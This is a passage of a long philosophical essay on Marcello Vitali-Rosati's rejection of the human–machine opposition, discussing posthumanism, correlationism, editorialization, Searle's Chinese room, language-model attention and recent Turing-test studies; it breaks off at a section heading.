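# Marcello Vitali-Rosati's rejection of the opposition between humans and machines

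## Vitali-Rosati and the opposition he rejects

Marcello Vitali-Rosati is a philosopher at the Université de Montréal who writes, mostly in French, about digital culture. He argues that people always think and write through material and technical means, from notebooks to file formats and programming languages, and that "human" and "machine" do not name two opposites that existed before they were brought together. He therefore rejects the human–machine opposition, the view that humans and machines are two separate kinds, each defined by what the other lacks. Much public talk about AI, both hopeful and fearful, presupposes this view. For example, the idea that machines are catching up with humans assumes that the two were separate to begin with.

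He studied philosophy and literature and holds a doctorate from the universities of Pisa and Paris IV, according to IGI Global's author page, *Marcello Vitali-Rosati*. His early books began with the philosophers Emmanuel Levinas and Maurice Merleau-Ponty and moved towards the virtual and digital identity. The Research Laboratory on Digital Textualities' *Active members* page lists him as a full professor in Montréal's department of French literature and holder of a Canada Research Chair. He also edits the journal *Sens public* and directs the development of publishing platforms, editing software for scholars and a collaborative edition of the Greek Anthology, a large collection of ancient epigrams. He has overseen the development of some of the tools he writes about, which may explain his impatience with the idea that technology merely carries a text from writer to reader.

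### The texts, from 2011 to 2024

Vitali-Rosati made an early statement of the argument in a book review, *Une philosophie du numérique* (2011). It discusses *Pour un humanisme numérique* by Milad Doueihi, a scholar of digital culture who wanted to get past the "cliché" of a conflict between man and machine. For Doueihi, digital technology has changed from a set of tools into a culture with its own forms of friendship and memory. He sees the people who live in it as digital humans, whereas an older view saw them as humans who happen to use computers.

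Vitali-Rosati admired the book but asked how anyone could criticise a culture that supplies the categories in which they think. Doueihi replies that forgetting leaves people room to invent, though digital memory tends to prevent forgetting. He then turns to a science-fiction story by Philip K. Dick about a "variable man" who can enter the code and change it. Vitali-Rosati takes up that figure as a possible theoretical tool, but it is more an image than an argument, and anyone who believes that tools shape thought still faces the difficulty.

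Ten years later, in *Pour une pensée préhumaine*, Vitali-Rosati (2021) treated the question as a metaphysical one. The article proposes an "original mediation", an access to the world that belongs to the world itself and does not begin with a human subject. He also finds the opposition in the name of his own field, "digital humanities". The name looks at first like an oxymoron, he writes, because popular imagination sets the feeling, unquantifiable human against the calculating machine.

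After ChatGPT went online in November 2022, Vitali-Rosati turned his argument to AI. In the abstract of the laboratory's talk *From Artificial Intelligence to Intelligence Definition Models* (2023), he says that the notion of AI rests on an opposition between human and machine "that it is necessary to question". He suggests using algorithms to build formal models of what people mean by "human", instead of following the usual plan of handing supposedly human tasks over to algorithms.

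Three publications followed within six weeks in the spring of 2024. On 27 March, Hermann published *Ce qui échappe à l'intelligence artificielle* ("What escapes artificial intelligence"), a collective volume edited by François Levin and Étienne Ollion. The laboratory's *Book launch* notice gives the title of Vitali-Rosati's chapter as "L'invention de l'humain : pour en finir avec l'opposition homme-machine", roughly "The invention of the human: to be done with the man–machine opposition". Levin and Ollion had organised a symposium of the same name as the volume. École polytechnique's *A look back at the symposium "What escapes artificial intelligence?"* (2021) describes its theme as whether AI has a boundary and what lies beyond it, which makes the volume a slightly odd fit for a chapter that calls for an end to the opposition.

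Vitali-Rosati (2024), *De l'intelligence artificielle aux modèles de définition de l'intelligence*, published on 15 April, is the longest treatment of AI in this group of texts. It keeps the title of the 2023 talk and develops the talk's proposal into a research programme. *Éloge du bug* ("In praise of the bug"), an essay on freedom in the digital age, followed on 7 May. The laboratory's *Publication of the essay Éloge du bug* (2024) reproduces the essay's opening, which begins with a smartphone advertisement and its promise that the product "just works".

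### The case for the opposition

The opposition has serious defenders, who start from a familiar difference. A person who answers a question normally understands it, means something by the answer and may have feelings about being asked. A pocket calculator that displays the right sum does none of this and only carries out steps that somebody else laid down. The American philosopher John Searle, whom Vitali-Rosati quotes at length, remarked in 1980 that his car and his adding machine understand nothing.

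In a lecture on the brain and thought, quoted in an article in La Vie des idées (2025), the French philosopher of science Georges Canguilhem called "conscious machine" and "artificial intelligence" improper expressions. He said scientists had legitimately used machines as models to guide research, but the metaphor then spread into commonplaces where it did not belong.

The psychoanalyst and neurophysiologist Miguel Benasayag worries instead that the development of AI will reduce the human being to a sum of functions. He objects in Communion and Liberation's *The machine of the world* (2024) that "the life of man is to exist, not to function as a machine".

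The opposition between humans and machines can rest on a view of what understanding is, how words ought to work, or what makes a life worth having. None of these versions depends on humans outperforming machines at anything.

Vitali-Rosati explains the opposition largely as a bid for superiority. He takes the history from work in posthuman studies, citing N. Katherine Hayles's *How We Became Posthuman* (1999) and Rosi Braidotti's *The Posthuman* (2013). On this account, human beings have repeatedly defined their "essence" in order to rank themselves above someone or something else. They have placed man, as the rational animal, above the other animals, men above women, one people above another, then humans above automata and now above computers. In each case, he says, the quality supposed to set the higher group apart tends to stay vague.

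The history plausibly explains why people care so much about the line between humans and machines, but it does not show that the line is in the wrong place. Someone can draw a distinction from a bad motive and still draw it correctly, and Benasayag could accept every entry in the series without giving up his point about existing and functioning.

### What rejecting the opposition could mean

Vitali-Rosati's rejection of the opposition could mean at least three different things, and a reader who confuses them will find his position either trivial or absurd. The dependence claim is that human thought depends on technical means. The boundary claim is that practices determine where the line between human and machine falls, and that other practices could place it elsewhere. The sameness claim is that humans and machines do not differ at all.

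One of these claims can be true without the others. A violinist depends on her violin but isn't made of it. Treaties set the border between two countries and can move it, but at any given time the laws on either side differ.

Vitali-Rosati holds the dependence claim. In 2021 he writes that the act of thinking corresponds to the material conditions of its production, among which he counts historical, political, social and economic conditions. In *Pour une multiplicité d'écrans*, a post-pandemic essay on screens, he observes that a lecture hall lets a large audience listen to one professor but does little for exchanges among the listeners. The room helps determine what can happen in it, and so does a video-conferencing program. In the same essay he says that the lockdowns made it impossible to set "real" social life against life "mediated" by screens, since for many people screens had become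 the only way to meet or to work. Technical mediation is a useful name for the part that tools, formats, languages and devices play in forming a thought or a text, beyond transmitting it.

Many people who disagree about AI would accept that thought depends on tools. *Aux miroirs de l'Intelligence Artificielle*, a conversation between Alombert, Verdier and Lemoine (2026), opens with the historian Melvin Kranzberg's dictum that technology is neither good nor bad, nor neutral, and its introduction attributes psychological, social and anthropological effects to AI. Even Benasayag needs some version of the dependence claim, because his question about what remains of a person who has delegated many functions to a computer only makes sense if tools change the people who use them. A defender of the opposition can therefore accept that thought needs tools and still insist that the thinker and the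 tool are two kinds of thing. Vitali-Rosati needs the claim about the boundary to rebut that reply.

### Posthumanism and intra-action

Vitali-Rosati draws on posthumanism, a body of theory that questions the fixed border between humans and animals, machines or things. He calls the label ambiguous because it covers approaches that often contradict one another. He distinguishes his own use from transhumanism, the hope for a technically augmented humanity that leaves the present one behind. He wants to question the idea of the human inherited from humanism. Braidotti's *Post-humanisme*, the opening chapter of her book in French translation, describes this human as "Man", the measure of all things, first in Protagoras and then in Leonardo's Vitruvian figure, with a near-limitless capacity to perfect himself. Following the American theorist Cary Wolfe, who builds on Hayles, Vitali-Rosati adds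 that posthumanism opposes the humanist fantasies of a mind without a body and a self that depends on nothing.

Vitali-Rosati relies most on the version by Karen Barad, a theorist with a background in physics. In *Meeting the Universe Halfway* (2007), Barad refuses to take the categories "human" and "nonhuman" as given, and examines the practices that stabilise or unsettle the boundary between them. Vitali-Rosati quotes the same sentence of Barad's making this point in both 2021 and 2024. In the 2024 article he turns it into three questions to ask before asking who is superior: how a definition of the human emerges, how a definition of the machine emerges, and how the boundary between them settles.

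Barad calls this kind of relation intra-action. In an intra-action, the things related become distinct only through the relation, whereas in an ordinary interaction they exist first and then affect each other. For example, before anyone gardens a patch of ground, it has plants but neither weeds nor crop. Weeding sorts the plants into those two groups, and it also makes someone a gardener and a bent piece of steel a hoe. A neighbour who likes dandelion salad will sort the same plants differently.

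The comparison understates the thesis in one respect, because the plants were there before the gardener. Vitali-Rosati denies that finished individuals exist before the sorting. He writes in 2021 that the relation between human and non-human comes before either of them, and he treats the human as something that discourse stabilises afterwards. For this reason he suggests that "prehumanism" might be the better word. In 2024 he applies intra-action to his own team's research on Greek epigrams, where programming languages, formal logic, literary tradition, the computers and even the researchers' physical and mental state mix in one process. Texts, researchers, machines and algorithms appear as separate only as certain boundaries settle within that process.

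This is a strong form of the boundary claim, and it invites the objection that anyone may then draw the line wherever they please. He tries to block that objection in the 2021 article by saying that reality offers resistance and cannot be shaped without limit. It is harder to tell from what he says how much reality resists a particular way of dividing humans from machines.

### Whether he denies every difference

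Vitali-Rosati's account leaves room for real differences between a person and a program, although some of his sentences suggest otherwise. Search engines, profiles and clicks make his colleague Michael Sinatra appear online as this particular person, and he concludes that digital environments "think" Michael Sinatra just as Vitali-Rosati himself can. Taken literally, this makes web platforms and a professor equals as thinkers. But he uses the word broadly. A few pages earlier, he says that such mediations are thoughts, or at least have the basic structure of thought, which he describes as a folding or reflection of being. A person and a program could share that structure and still differ considerably.

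Elsewhere he draws differences freely. The 2011 review contrasts digital memory, which is rigid and keeps only selected points of the past, with a more flexible memory that allows forgetting. He keeps this distinction but declines to call the flexible kind "human memory", because digital memory is human too. The 2024 article says that ChatGPT does not model consciousness and gives no importance to truth. It adds that ChatGPT could not retrieve a list of Proust's books, which quite rudimentary software can do. That last example is dated, since chatbots now query databases through external tools, but the change is consistent with his view. He had presented such gaps as features of one model and warned against reading them as limits of machines in general.

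The French scholar Franck Cochoy published an essay against hostility to AI in June 2025. According to a critical open letter in lundi.am (2025), he holds that refusing AI systems an intelligence of the same nature as ours is a form of anthropocentrism, and he puts the rejection of AI on a par with racism, sexism and speciesism. Vitali-Rosati's series of animals, women, peoples and automata clearly resembles this argument, but he draws a different conclusion. Cochoy, on his critics' account, calls machines intelligent, whereas Vitali-Rosati asks people to stop trying to make a supposed machine "intelligent" and to stop trying to prove that a supposed human is more so.

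Vitali-Rosati does not claim that humans and machines are the same, but he denies that their differences follow from two fixed natures, and so he also denies that anyone can know in advance what no machine will ever do. Alan Turing's list of things that people say machines cannot do includes enjoying strawberries and cream, and Vitali-Rosati answers that some other computational model might implement the idea of such a pleasure. A defender of the opposition will object that implementing the idea of a pleasure is different from having the pleasure. Vitali-Rosati would probably reply by asking for a definition of "having" that does more than point to whatever the program leaves out.

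## Thought as a material process that does not begin with humans

If humans and machines take shape only through relations, some relations must have existed before humans did. In *Pour une pensée préhumaine*, Vitali-Rosati begins with the sea and tries to show how that could be so.

The sea in front of us is vast, blue, perhaps beautiful, and salty, with 30 to 40 grams of dissolved salts per kilogram of seawater. Vitali-Rosati asks which of these descriptions remain true when nobody is there. We can't find out by going back to look, because the sea would then have an observer again.

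### A world without access, or access without a world

In 1689, John Locke distinguished a thing's primary qualities, which belong to it whether or not anyone perceives it, from its secondary qualities, which are only powers to produce sensations in us. On this view, the sea keeps its extent and chemical composition after we leave, but it is no longer blue or beautiful. Immanuel Kant objected that nobody can establish such a division, because whoever describes the supposedly independent qualities is still a perceiving subject. We know how things appear to us and cannot compare the appearance with the thing in itself.

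This leaves two unattractive positions, which Vitali-Rosati, following the contemporary French philosopher Quentin Meillassoux, calls dogmatic realism and correlationism. Dogmatic realists assert that a world exists independently of us, but they cannot prove it, because any proof would depend on our experience. Correlationists hold that we have access only to the relation between thought and being, never to either alone. They avoid the unprovable claim but risk reducing reality to our access to it. Vitali-Rosati worries that each person could then see the world they wish for, and that nobody would have grounds for answering a conspiracy theory or a denial of historical fact. He admits that he slightly caricatures both positions and that no philosopher worthy of the name holds either so naively.

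Statements about the distant past raise a further problem for correlationism. Geologists date the Cretaceous period from about 145 to 66 million years ago, when there were no humans to perceive anything. Meillassoux calls such statements "ancestral". A correlationist can accept them only with the qualification that the Cretaceous is a past that we, today, project backwards. But a geologist who says that a rock formed 100 million years ago means that it formed then, before anyone could think about it, so the qualification changes the meaning of her statement.

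### Original mediation and Meillassoux's objection

Vitali-Rosati keeps the correlationist's link between world and access but removes the human from it. With original mediation, the world and the access to it come about together, whereas in the usual picture the world comes first and a subject then gains access to it. If access to the Cretaceous was already part of the Cretaceous, the geologist's statement does not depend on a human witness. Vitali-Rosati finds precedents for this view in the idealism of Hegel and George Berkeley, for whom the world consists of ideas.

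Meillassoux had already criticised this move, which he calls the hypostasis of the correlation: turning a relation into something that exists by itself. A philosopher who makes the correlation eternal can account for the Cretaceous, but only by positing an "ancestral witness", such as an attentive God to whom every event appears. A strict correlationist cannot justify positing that witness. Meillassoux writes that we know of no correlation outside humans and cannot step outside ourselves to discover whether one is possible.

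According to Vitali-Rosati, this objection is dogmatic too, because it takes for granted what an individual is, what a human is and what thinking is. He thinks it rests on Descartes's "I think", the certainty of a subject who posits the world by thinking it. Friedrich Nietzsche mocked that certainty. He observed that a thought comes when it wants to, not when I want it to, and concluded that something thinks but that we only suppose this something is an "I".

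Vitali-Rosati therefore keeps two requirements from correlationism: there is no world without access to it, and that access must be concretely embodied. Neither requires a human body. He even argues that there must be an "it thinks" before anyone can speak of an "I think", because the human emerges from relations that are already under way.

The reply does not fully answer the objection, because Meillassoux's sentence is about what we know and could find out, while Vitali-Rosati answers the stronger claim that a correlation can exist only in human individuals. Someone could give up Descartes's self and still say they know of no correlation outside human individuals. Citing Nietzsche is also awkward, because Nietzsche goes on to say in the same passage that even "something thinks" goes too far and already interprets what happens, which makes "it thinks" a supposition too.

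Vitali-Rosati sees part of this danger. He imagines a critic who calls prehuman mediation a disguised dogmatic realism, one more thing beyond us that we assert without proof. He turns the charge of dogmatism around and also answers that a mediation is no longer a mere fancy once we can point to its material form. He prefers the term "inscription" to "embodiment", which still suggests a human body.

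Material inscriptions differ from one another, so Vitali-Rosati concludes that there are many mediations and that being itself is plural. He uses the term "metaontology" for the study of these "multiple beings" (*Être-multiples*), a reality that resists us but does not reduce to a single Being. Berkeley and Kant had argued against Locke that even the supposedly primary qualities depend on a perceiver. Metaontology reverses this criticism by treating all qualities as primary, including blue, because the sea includes the material conditions under which something sees it as blue. Those conditions also help to define the observer, and Vitali-Rosati remarks that he might be a fly if he saw the sea in some other colour.

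### Editorialization

The argument now depends on finding mediations that take place in something other than human beings. Vitali-Rosati looks first to digital environments and to his theory of editorialization. In *Qu'est-ce que l'éditorialisation ?* (2016), he defined editorialization as the set of dynamics that produce digital space, and explained these dynamics as interactions between people's actions and a digital environment.

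Vitali-Rosati (2020) gives the example of a restaurant on the review site TripAdvisor in *Pour une théorie de l'éditorialisation*. He points out that a review, besides describing the restaurant, makes it easier or harder to find and helps settle whether it counts as a fish restaurant or a meat restaurant. He compares a change in its ranking on the site to a move along the same street. An account of what the restaurant is should therefore include its ranking, reviews and visibility on Google, along with its address, owners and menu.

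Vitali-Rosati revised his definition of editorialization several times, partly to remove the opposition between humans and machines. An early, narrow version covered the tools, structures and practices that produce and organise content on the web. He came to find it dualist, with humans on one side and machines that shape their actions on the other. A broad version covered every collective way of negotiating reality, so almost everything counted as editorialization. The 2016 definition combined the two, but a reader could still take it to describe people interacting with machines. In the latest version, various forces and actions constitute digital space, and persons, communities, algorithms and platforms become identifiable only afterwards. In *Media do not exist* (2019), Larrue and Vitali-Rosati similarly challenge the notion of a medium and speak of "mediating conjunctures".

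Vitali-Rosati holds that the human derives from interactions among things that include technology. One could object that people built digital environments, so these only extend human thought. He replies that this objection assumes humans were fully formed before they made tools.

Vitali-Rosati's own account of Google poses a greater problem for his position. In the 2020 article he says that the access digital environments provide is there "even without us", but later explains that a search engine nobody uses cannot structure anything, since its ranking would have no effect. These statements can both be true if "without us" means without any particular observer. A restaurant, for example, keeps its place in the ranking while its owner sleeps. But on that reading, the mediation still depends on people in general.

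### Whether the rocks had access to the Cretaceous

Vitali-Rosati admits that digital examples come too late in history to settle the matter, and he returns to geology. Geologists know about the Cretaceous by studying layers of rock, including stratotypes, the standard reference sections for a stretch of geological time. He argues that something had access to the Cretaceous and that today's science has access to that something. In his view, the being of the Cretaceous is the whole set of material conditions through which it appears, including the rock layers.

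"Mediation" here means more than physical interaction because it involves a lasting trace. A wave that breaks on a beach leaves a pattern in the sand, which the next wave removes, while mud that hardens around a shell can keep its shape for 100 million years.

Pierre Lévy, a philosopher who had read Vitali-Rosati's article in draft, emphasizes such traces in *Être et mémoire* (2019). He argues that being depends on memory, because the present keeps vanishing and nothing could exist without some form of conservation. He describes layers of memory that build up from particles and atoms through genes and nervous systems to human symbols. He takes mediation to mean keeping a record, which is narrower than interacting. But he also distinguishes writing in general from symbolic writing, and therefore being from human being.

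Vitali-Rosati's broad definition of thought, as a folding or reflection of being, does not distinguish resembling a thing from thinking about it. The print in the mud reflects the shell in that it has the same shape, but nothing in the mud takes it to be the print of a shell or could be mistaken about the shell. A person who thinks about the sea can be mistaken about it. If prehuman thought cannot be mistaken about anything, it is not what the correlationist meant by "thought", and Vitali-Rosati has changed the subject of the dispute.

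Events that left no trace raise another question. Suppose a raindrop fell on a fern in the Cretaceous and left no mark in any rock. If existence requires a lasting inscription, the raindrop never fell, and erosion is still removing events from the past. If the drop's contact with the leaf was enough for the event to exist, then mediation is physical interaction.

Vitali-Rosati would probably choose the contact, since he says that mediation is always at work. His view then becomes a realism about relations, in which things are only what they do to one another. This removes the need for a human witness, but it does not prove that the contacts took place, so on this point his position is no stronger than the dogmatic realist's.

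### How formats and tools take part in writing

His claims about writing can hold even if rocks do not think, because they depend only on the weaker idea that thought always has some material form and that the form affects the thought. A lecture abstract on Écritures numériques (2022), the site of his research chair, puts this much more strongly: "Tools, protocols, algorithms, formats… think." The lecture compares docx, the file format of Microsoft Word, with Stylo, a text editor for scholars that the chair developed.

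An author using Word often makes a section heading by choosing larger, bolder letters, and the file records only their size and weight. A human reader guesses that the line is a heading, but publishing software may not detect it, so an editor has to mark up the article again. In Stylo, the author instead types a hash sign in front of a heading and can label a phrase as a definition or a concept. Authors therefore have to decide what each part of their text is as they write it.

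Word also has heading styles, which serve some of the same purposes, so the two programs differ more in what they encourage than in what they allow. The choice of program still affects how an author divides up an argument and what a search engine can later find in it, which makes it a modest and convincing example of technical mediation.

Some of Vitali-Rosati's colleagues thought formats and markup were beneath them. In *Pensée et collectif dans la matérialité de nos écritures*, Fauchié, Mellet and Vitali-Rosati (2023) recall that one responded to a blog post by Vitali-Rosati on formats by tweeting that people should just read the text, and mocked those who tinker with the typesetting system LaTeX instead of working. Others, all men, said scholars should leave markup to "a secretary".

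Fauchié and colleagues find the same attitude in an ancient story about the philosopher Plotinus. According to his student Porphyry, Plotinus composed a whole work in his head and then wrote it down as if he were copying from a book. On this view, thinking ends before writing starts, and writing is menial work. Fauchié and colleagues connect this view with a long habit of assigning form to men and matter to women. They hold instead that there is no immaterial thought and that "what thinks is the inscription".

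They also tried the idea out in a three-hour workshop, where researchers answered questions together on a pad, an online page that several people can edit at once. A video call and a chat ran alongside. Chat messages appeared in the order they arrived, but on the pad people could insert a sentence into the middle of someone else's argument, and they regularly did so to react or to ask for more. The software stored 12,531 successive states of the text.

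The layout of the page clearly affected how the group developed its ideas, but the pad cannot have determined the result alone. It allowed participants to delete one another's sentences, and they seldom did. The organisers suspect that academic habits held them back, since scholars tend to treat a sentence as its author's property.

The organisers' research group had already produced a bilingual manifesto on literature and media, partly with the translation program DeepL. The manifesto, published by the Canadian Comparative Literature Association (CCLA, 2020), says that "thinking is only this materiality". It concludes that if thinking is inscription, people should not leave it to private companies, and formats, protocols and tools should be open and free.

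### Alombert's case for keeping the contrast

The workshop supports the claim that "there is no thought without inscription," but not the claim that "inscription is what thinks." Even the manifesto's formula does not imply the second claim. A wave is nothing but moving water, yet most water is not a wave. Similarly, thought could consist entirely of material processes without every file format or program being a thinker.

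The French philosopher Anne Alombert, in *L’intelligence artificielle peut-elle être collective ?* (2025), accepts the first claim and resists the second. She agrees that writing systems do more than carry ready-made messages. Following the psychologist Lev Vygotsky and the anthropologist Jack Goody, she says they profoundly change people's mental functions and ways of thinking. She also cites the neuroscience and literature scholar Maryanne Wolf, who found that moving from print to digital media changes how people read and affects the connections in their brains.

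Yet she objects to expressions such as "machine learning" and "artificial intelligence", because they attribute to devices mental capacities traditionally reserved for persons. She takes this criticism partly from Gilbert Simondon, a philosopher of technology who attacked the myth of the robot as a double of man, with a soul and a separate existence. She points out that people design, produce and use these machines. She would rather ask how automating language affects people's minds and societies than whether machines will ever think.

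Her answer starts from Plato's *Phaedrus*, in which King Thamus fears that people who rely on written texts will stop exercising their memory and will recite things they have not understood. Alombert argues that with ChatGPT, people hand over expression as well. To express something, people draw on their memories and experience and imagine someone to address, whereas a large language model calculates probable sequences of signs from past texts.

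She concludes that such programs eliminate whatever is original. That does not follow, because a series of probable steps can still lead to an original sentence or idea. But her contrast between a speaker with a past and a program that calculates does not depend on the program being unoriginal.

Like Benasayag, Alombert can accept that people depend on tools and still keep the contrast between minds and machines. In worrying about delegation, she also assumes that text the program generates can't replace a person's own practice in expressing things.

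Manuel Zacklad, an information scientist, raised a similar objection, arguing that it makes no sense to treat subjects as nodes of the same kind as technical artefacts. Vitali-Rosati grants this for the study of communication but replies that the task of philosophy is to ask what a "subject" is in the first place. He could tell Alombert that her speaker's memory and imagined reader also come from language, writing and other people. That would show that the speaker is a product of mediation, but not that the program is a speaker.

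Alombert and Vitali-Rosati are closer politically than their different vocabularies make them seem. Alombert quotes Georges Canguilhem's warning that talk of intelligent machines hides the decision-makers behind the machine's anonymity, and the manifesto expresses concern about companies' control over the means of writing. Her wording has an advantage here, because someone who hears that docx "thinks" may forget that people at Microsoft decided how it works. Vitali-Rosati could question her use of "memory" and "imagination" to set human expression apart, since she doesn't say exactly what a program would have to do or be to have them.

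## Defining intelligence without a contest between humans and machines

When people say that only humans have memory, imagination or understanding, Vitali-Rosati tends to ask what they mean by that word. In his April 2024 article, he turns this question into a method, and he begins with a misquotation.

### Tesler's remark

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter credited the computer scientist Larry Tesler with the "theorem" that artificial intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet. After writing a program that plays chess, for example, programmers decide that real AI would need intuition, and after writing one that composes sonnets, they decide that it would need feelings. On this picture, human intelligence stays fixed and machines approach it without ever reaching it.

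Tesler wrote on his website that he had actually said, "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". He meant that many people define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, so they conclude that anything a machine or an animal can do isn't intelligence. In this version, humans keep redefining their intelligence as machines advance. Once a machine plays chess, people say human intelligence lies in speaking a natural language, and once a machine does that, they say it lies in intentionality, the capacity of thoughts to be about something, and then in feelings. Vitali-Rosati sees this as the old habit of defining humans in a way that ranks them above others.

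The two versions are more similar than he suggests, because the goal moves after each success in both. But in Hofstadter's version researchers revise the name of their field, while in Tesler's people revise their idea of themselves.

Alan Turing noticed the habit in 1950, when he listed things that machines supposedly can never do, such as fall in love or learn from experience. He thought such claims mostly rested on induction. People have seen thousands of machines that couldn't do these things, and they conclude that no machine ever will.

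Changing what counts as intelligence after a machine succeeds can be justified, though. Before chess programs existed, people could reasonably believe that playing chess well required general intelligence. When a program won by searching through huge numbers of moves, they learned that it didn't, and they had good reason to stop treating skill at chess as a sign of intelligence.

### The Chinese room

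Vitali-Rosati's main example of someone who leaves the human advantage vague is John Searle, who devised the Chinese room thought experiment. In it, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book in his own language. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he answers by looking up the shapes of the characters and copying out the ones the rules prescribe. His answers may be so good that the people outside take him for a Chinese speaker, yet he understands none of them. A computer also handles symbols by rules, so Searle concludes that such rules, or syntax, never amount to meaning.

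Vitali-Rosati objects that Searle explains syntax precisely, down to the tables the man consults, but for meaning he only appeals to the reader's feeling of understanding something. Meaning then becomes whatever syntax is not, so Searle can dismiss any precise account of meaning an opponent offers as more syntax.

This complaint shows why it is hard to argue with Searle, but it does not refute him. A thing can exist before anyone has a formal definition of it. People could tell water from oil before chemists knew about hydrogen, and patients know they are in pain without a theory of pain. Searle also says more than Vitali-Rosati allows. He reports that he understands stories in English, less well in French, even less in German, and not at all in Chinese, and such degrees of understanding are familiar to anyone who has partly followed a conversation in a foreign language.

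Requiring a formal definition may also beg the question. Searle claims that formal rules cannot capture meaning, so a critic who accepts only formal accounts of meaning has assumed from the start that Searle is wrong.

Vitali-Rosati's complaint is stronger in disputed cases. Familiar examples remind us what it is like to understand, but they don't show what to look for in a program. To settle that, Searle needs to explain what the man in the room lacks, and the reader's feeling of understanding doesn't explain it.

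### Meaning as relations between words

Language models offer the kind of definition that Vitali-Rosati finds lacking in Searle. In the 1980s, many programmers built expert systems, which apply explicit rules. Natural language proved too complicated for these systems, which encouraged the belief that human speech is beyond calculation. Developers of language models instead let a program extract regularities from a very large body of text. Vitali-Rosati compares this to how children learn their mother tongue without anyone explaining the subjunctive, though he notes that the linguist Noam Chomsky rejects this account of how children learn.

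The program calculates how likely words are to occur before or after other words and represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers. Words that appear in similar contexts, such as "cat" and "dog", get similar lists. On this approach, a word's meaning is its relation to all the other words in a given body of text. Vitali-Rosati traces the idea to the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure, who saw language as a self-contained system.

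The models behind ChatGPT also use "attention", which gives some words in a passage more weight than others. In "the violin didn't fit in the case because it was too big", the word "violin" matters more for interpreting "it" than "because" does. The program computes a vector called a query for "it" and compares it with another vector, a key, for each word in the passage. The better the match, the larger the weight *w* that the word receives. The program then adds up a third set of vectors, the values *v*, in proportion to these weights:

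output = *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ

Vitali-Rosati reads this formula as a partial definition of human intelligence, in which meaning depends on what one pays attention to. He summarises ChatGPT's whole definition roughly as the ability to continue any series of words with a likely next series, giving more weight to the important words and following the linguistic manners a Western public expects.

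Vitali-Rosati claims only that this definition of intelligence or meaning is clear and formal, not that it is the right one. He argues that ChatGPT proves the definition unambiguous by passing the Turing test. But any program that runs follows unambiguous instructions, even if it produces gibberish. Passing the test would instead show that the definition is enough for conversing like a person. As he admits, this does not affect Searle's argument, because Searle denies that meaning is a matter of behaviour.

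The mathematician Giuseppe Longo describes the same kind of calculation in *La créativité du vivant face à l’émergence des corrélations* but refuses to call its result meaning. He gives the example of a model that assigns "pizza" a higher probability than "wood" after "Marie's favourite dish is". The model can do this because people wrote meaningful sentences in particular situations, but the mathematics treats what they wrote as generic points in a network.

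Longo argues that human meaning depends on having a body and a history. It begins with an animal that has to coordinate its movements in space, and people produce new meaning when they take risks in new situations, as a jazz singer does when she tries out a variation on a standard in front of an audience. Longo compares a program's output to a cloud in which we happen to see an aunt's profile.

The comparison with clouds is weak because a cloud seldom looks like a particular person and cannot answer a follow-up question, while a language model's sentences repeatedly fit the question. Longo reasonably credits the people who wrote the original texts, but that implies the model has preserved something of what they meant.

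Longo's main objection is harder for Vitali-Rosati to answer than Searle's, because Longo identifies what the definition of meaning leaves out. Vitali-Rosati insists that thought depends on its material and historical conditions, so a definition of meaning that mentions only words fits badly with the rest of his philosophy. He can answer that it is one definition among several, and that its omissions are easy to see because it is exact. But Longo considers it a major conceptual error to confuse probabilities with human meaning, and adding more definitions would not correct that error.

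### Whether ChatGPT passes the Turing test

Vitali-Rosati wrote in April 2024 that ChatGPT easily passes the Turing test. He meant the test as computer scientists usually understand it, in which a judge exchanges text with a person and a machine and tries to pick out the person. The evidence suggests he was too confident about the models of that time.

In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4-Turbo at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. Judges could question the program and a person for as long as they liked, and took about 14 minutes on average. Of 37 judges, 36 identified the program. The researchers had told it to answer in formal language and in no more than two sentences, which may have helped the judges identify it. For comparison, the researchers also staged Turing's original game, in which a man pretends to be a woman, and only 16 of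 37 judges answered correctly.

Newer models have passed the Turing test, usually when instructed to play a character. In a study published in PNAS in May 2026, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, according to the newsletter Popular AI (*AI passed the Turing test. The unsettling part is how*, 2026). GPT-4.5's instructions described an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang.

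Those games lasted five minutes, and Temtsin and colleagues suspect that short time limits explain such successes. But they also report that when the test was repeated with 15-minute games, judges identified GPT-5 only 41% of the time, less often than they would have by guessing. In their own experiment, too, the length of a game did not predict whether the judge was right.

In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail in Finnish because its training data probably contained much less Finnish than English. They let the model write its own instructions. In the final verdicts, 17 of 36 judges correctly identified the human, 16 chose the program, and three were too unsure to count either way. Many judges took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author, and this misled them more often than it helped.

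Segersven and Henttonen conclude that the test measures whether a program can pass as a member of a particular community. In an earlier test among rock climbers, a model got the slang and the facts right, but its answers about fear and the discipline of training were unconvincing. That seems to support Longo's point about the body. In the Finnish test, however, judges who looked for signs of bodily and sensory experience did no better than chance, although they tried this only 14 times.

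These results fit Vitali-Rosati's wider philosophy better than his remark about ChatGPT does. Whether a machine passes depends partly on the judges and what they consider typically human, so the test does not locate a fixed border between humans and machines.

### What makes a definition good

On Vitali-Rosati's reading, Turing proposed a test of behaviour because he thought nobody could define thinking formally. Vitali-Rosati believes a formal definition is possible even for consciousness. He says a good definition is clear, formal and unambiguous, while a bad one is vague and ideological. Unlike Plato, he does not believe that concepts have essences, so a concept can have several good definitions, none of them final. He calls a formal, testable definition of one ability a model of definition of intelligence.

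Vitali-Rosati's example is the integrated information theory of the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi. Roughly, Tononi equates consciousness with the degree to which a system forms a whole that is more than its separate parts. Vitali-Rosati reports Tononi's preliminary conclusion that complex systems based on neural networks are not very conscious, and that some simpler technologies that would fail a Turing test are more conscious. To Vitali-Rosati, this suggests that skill with language need not go together with consciousness.

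A sceptic could see the same result as a reason to drop the definition. If a formula ranks a simple device above a program that can hold a conversation, we may have learned something about the device, or the formula may measure something other than consciousness. Vitali-Rosati's criteria can't settle which is true, because an absurd definition can meet all of them. For example, "A thing is conscious if it weighs more than a kilogram" is clear, formal and unambiguous. He also needs a way to check definitions against cases, and his research on Greek poetry provides one.

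### Variations in the Greek Anthology

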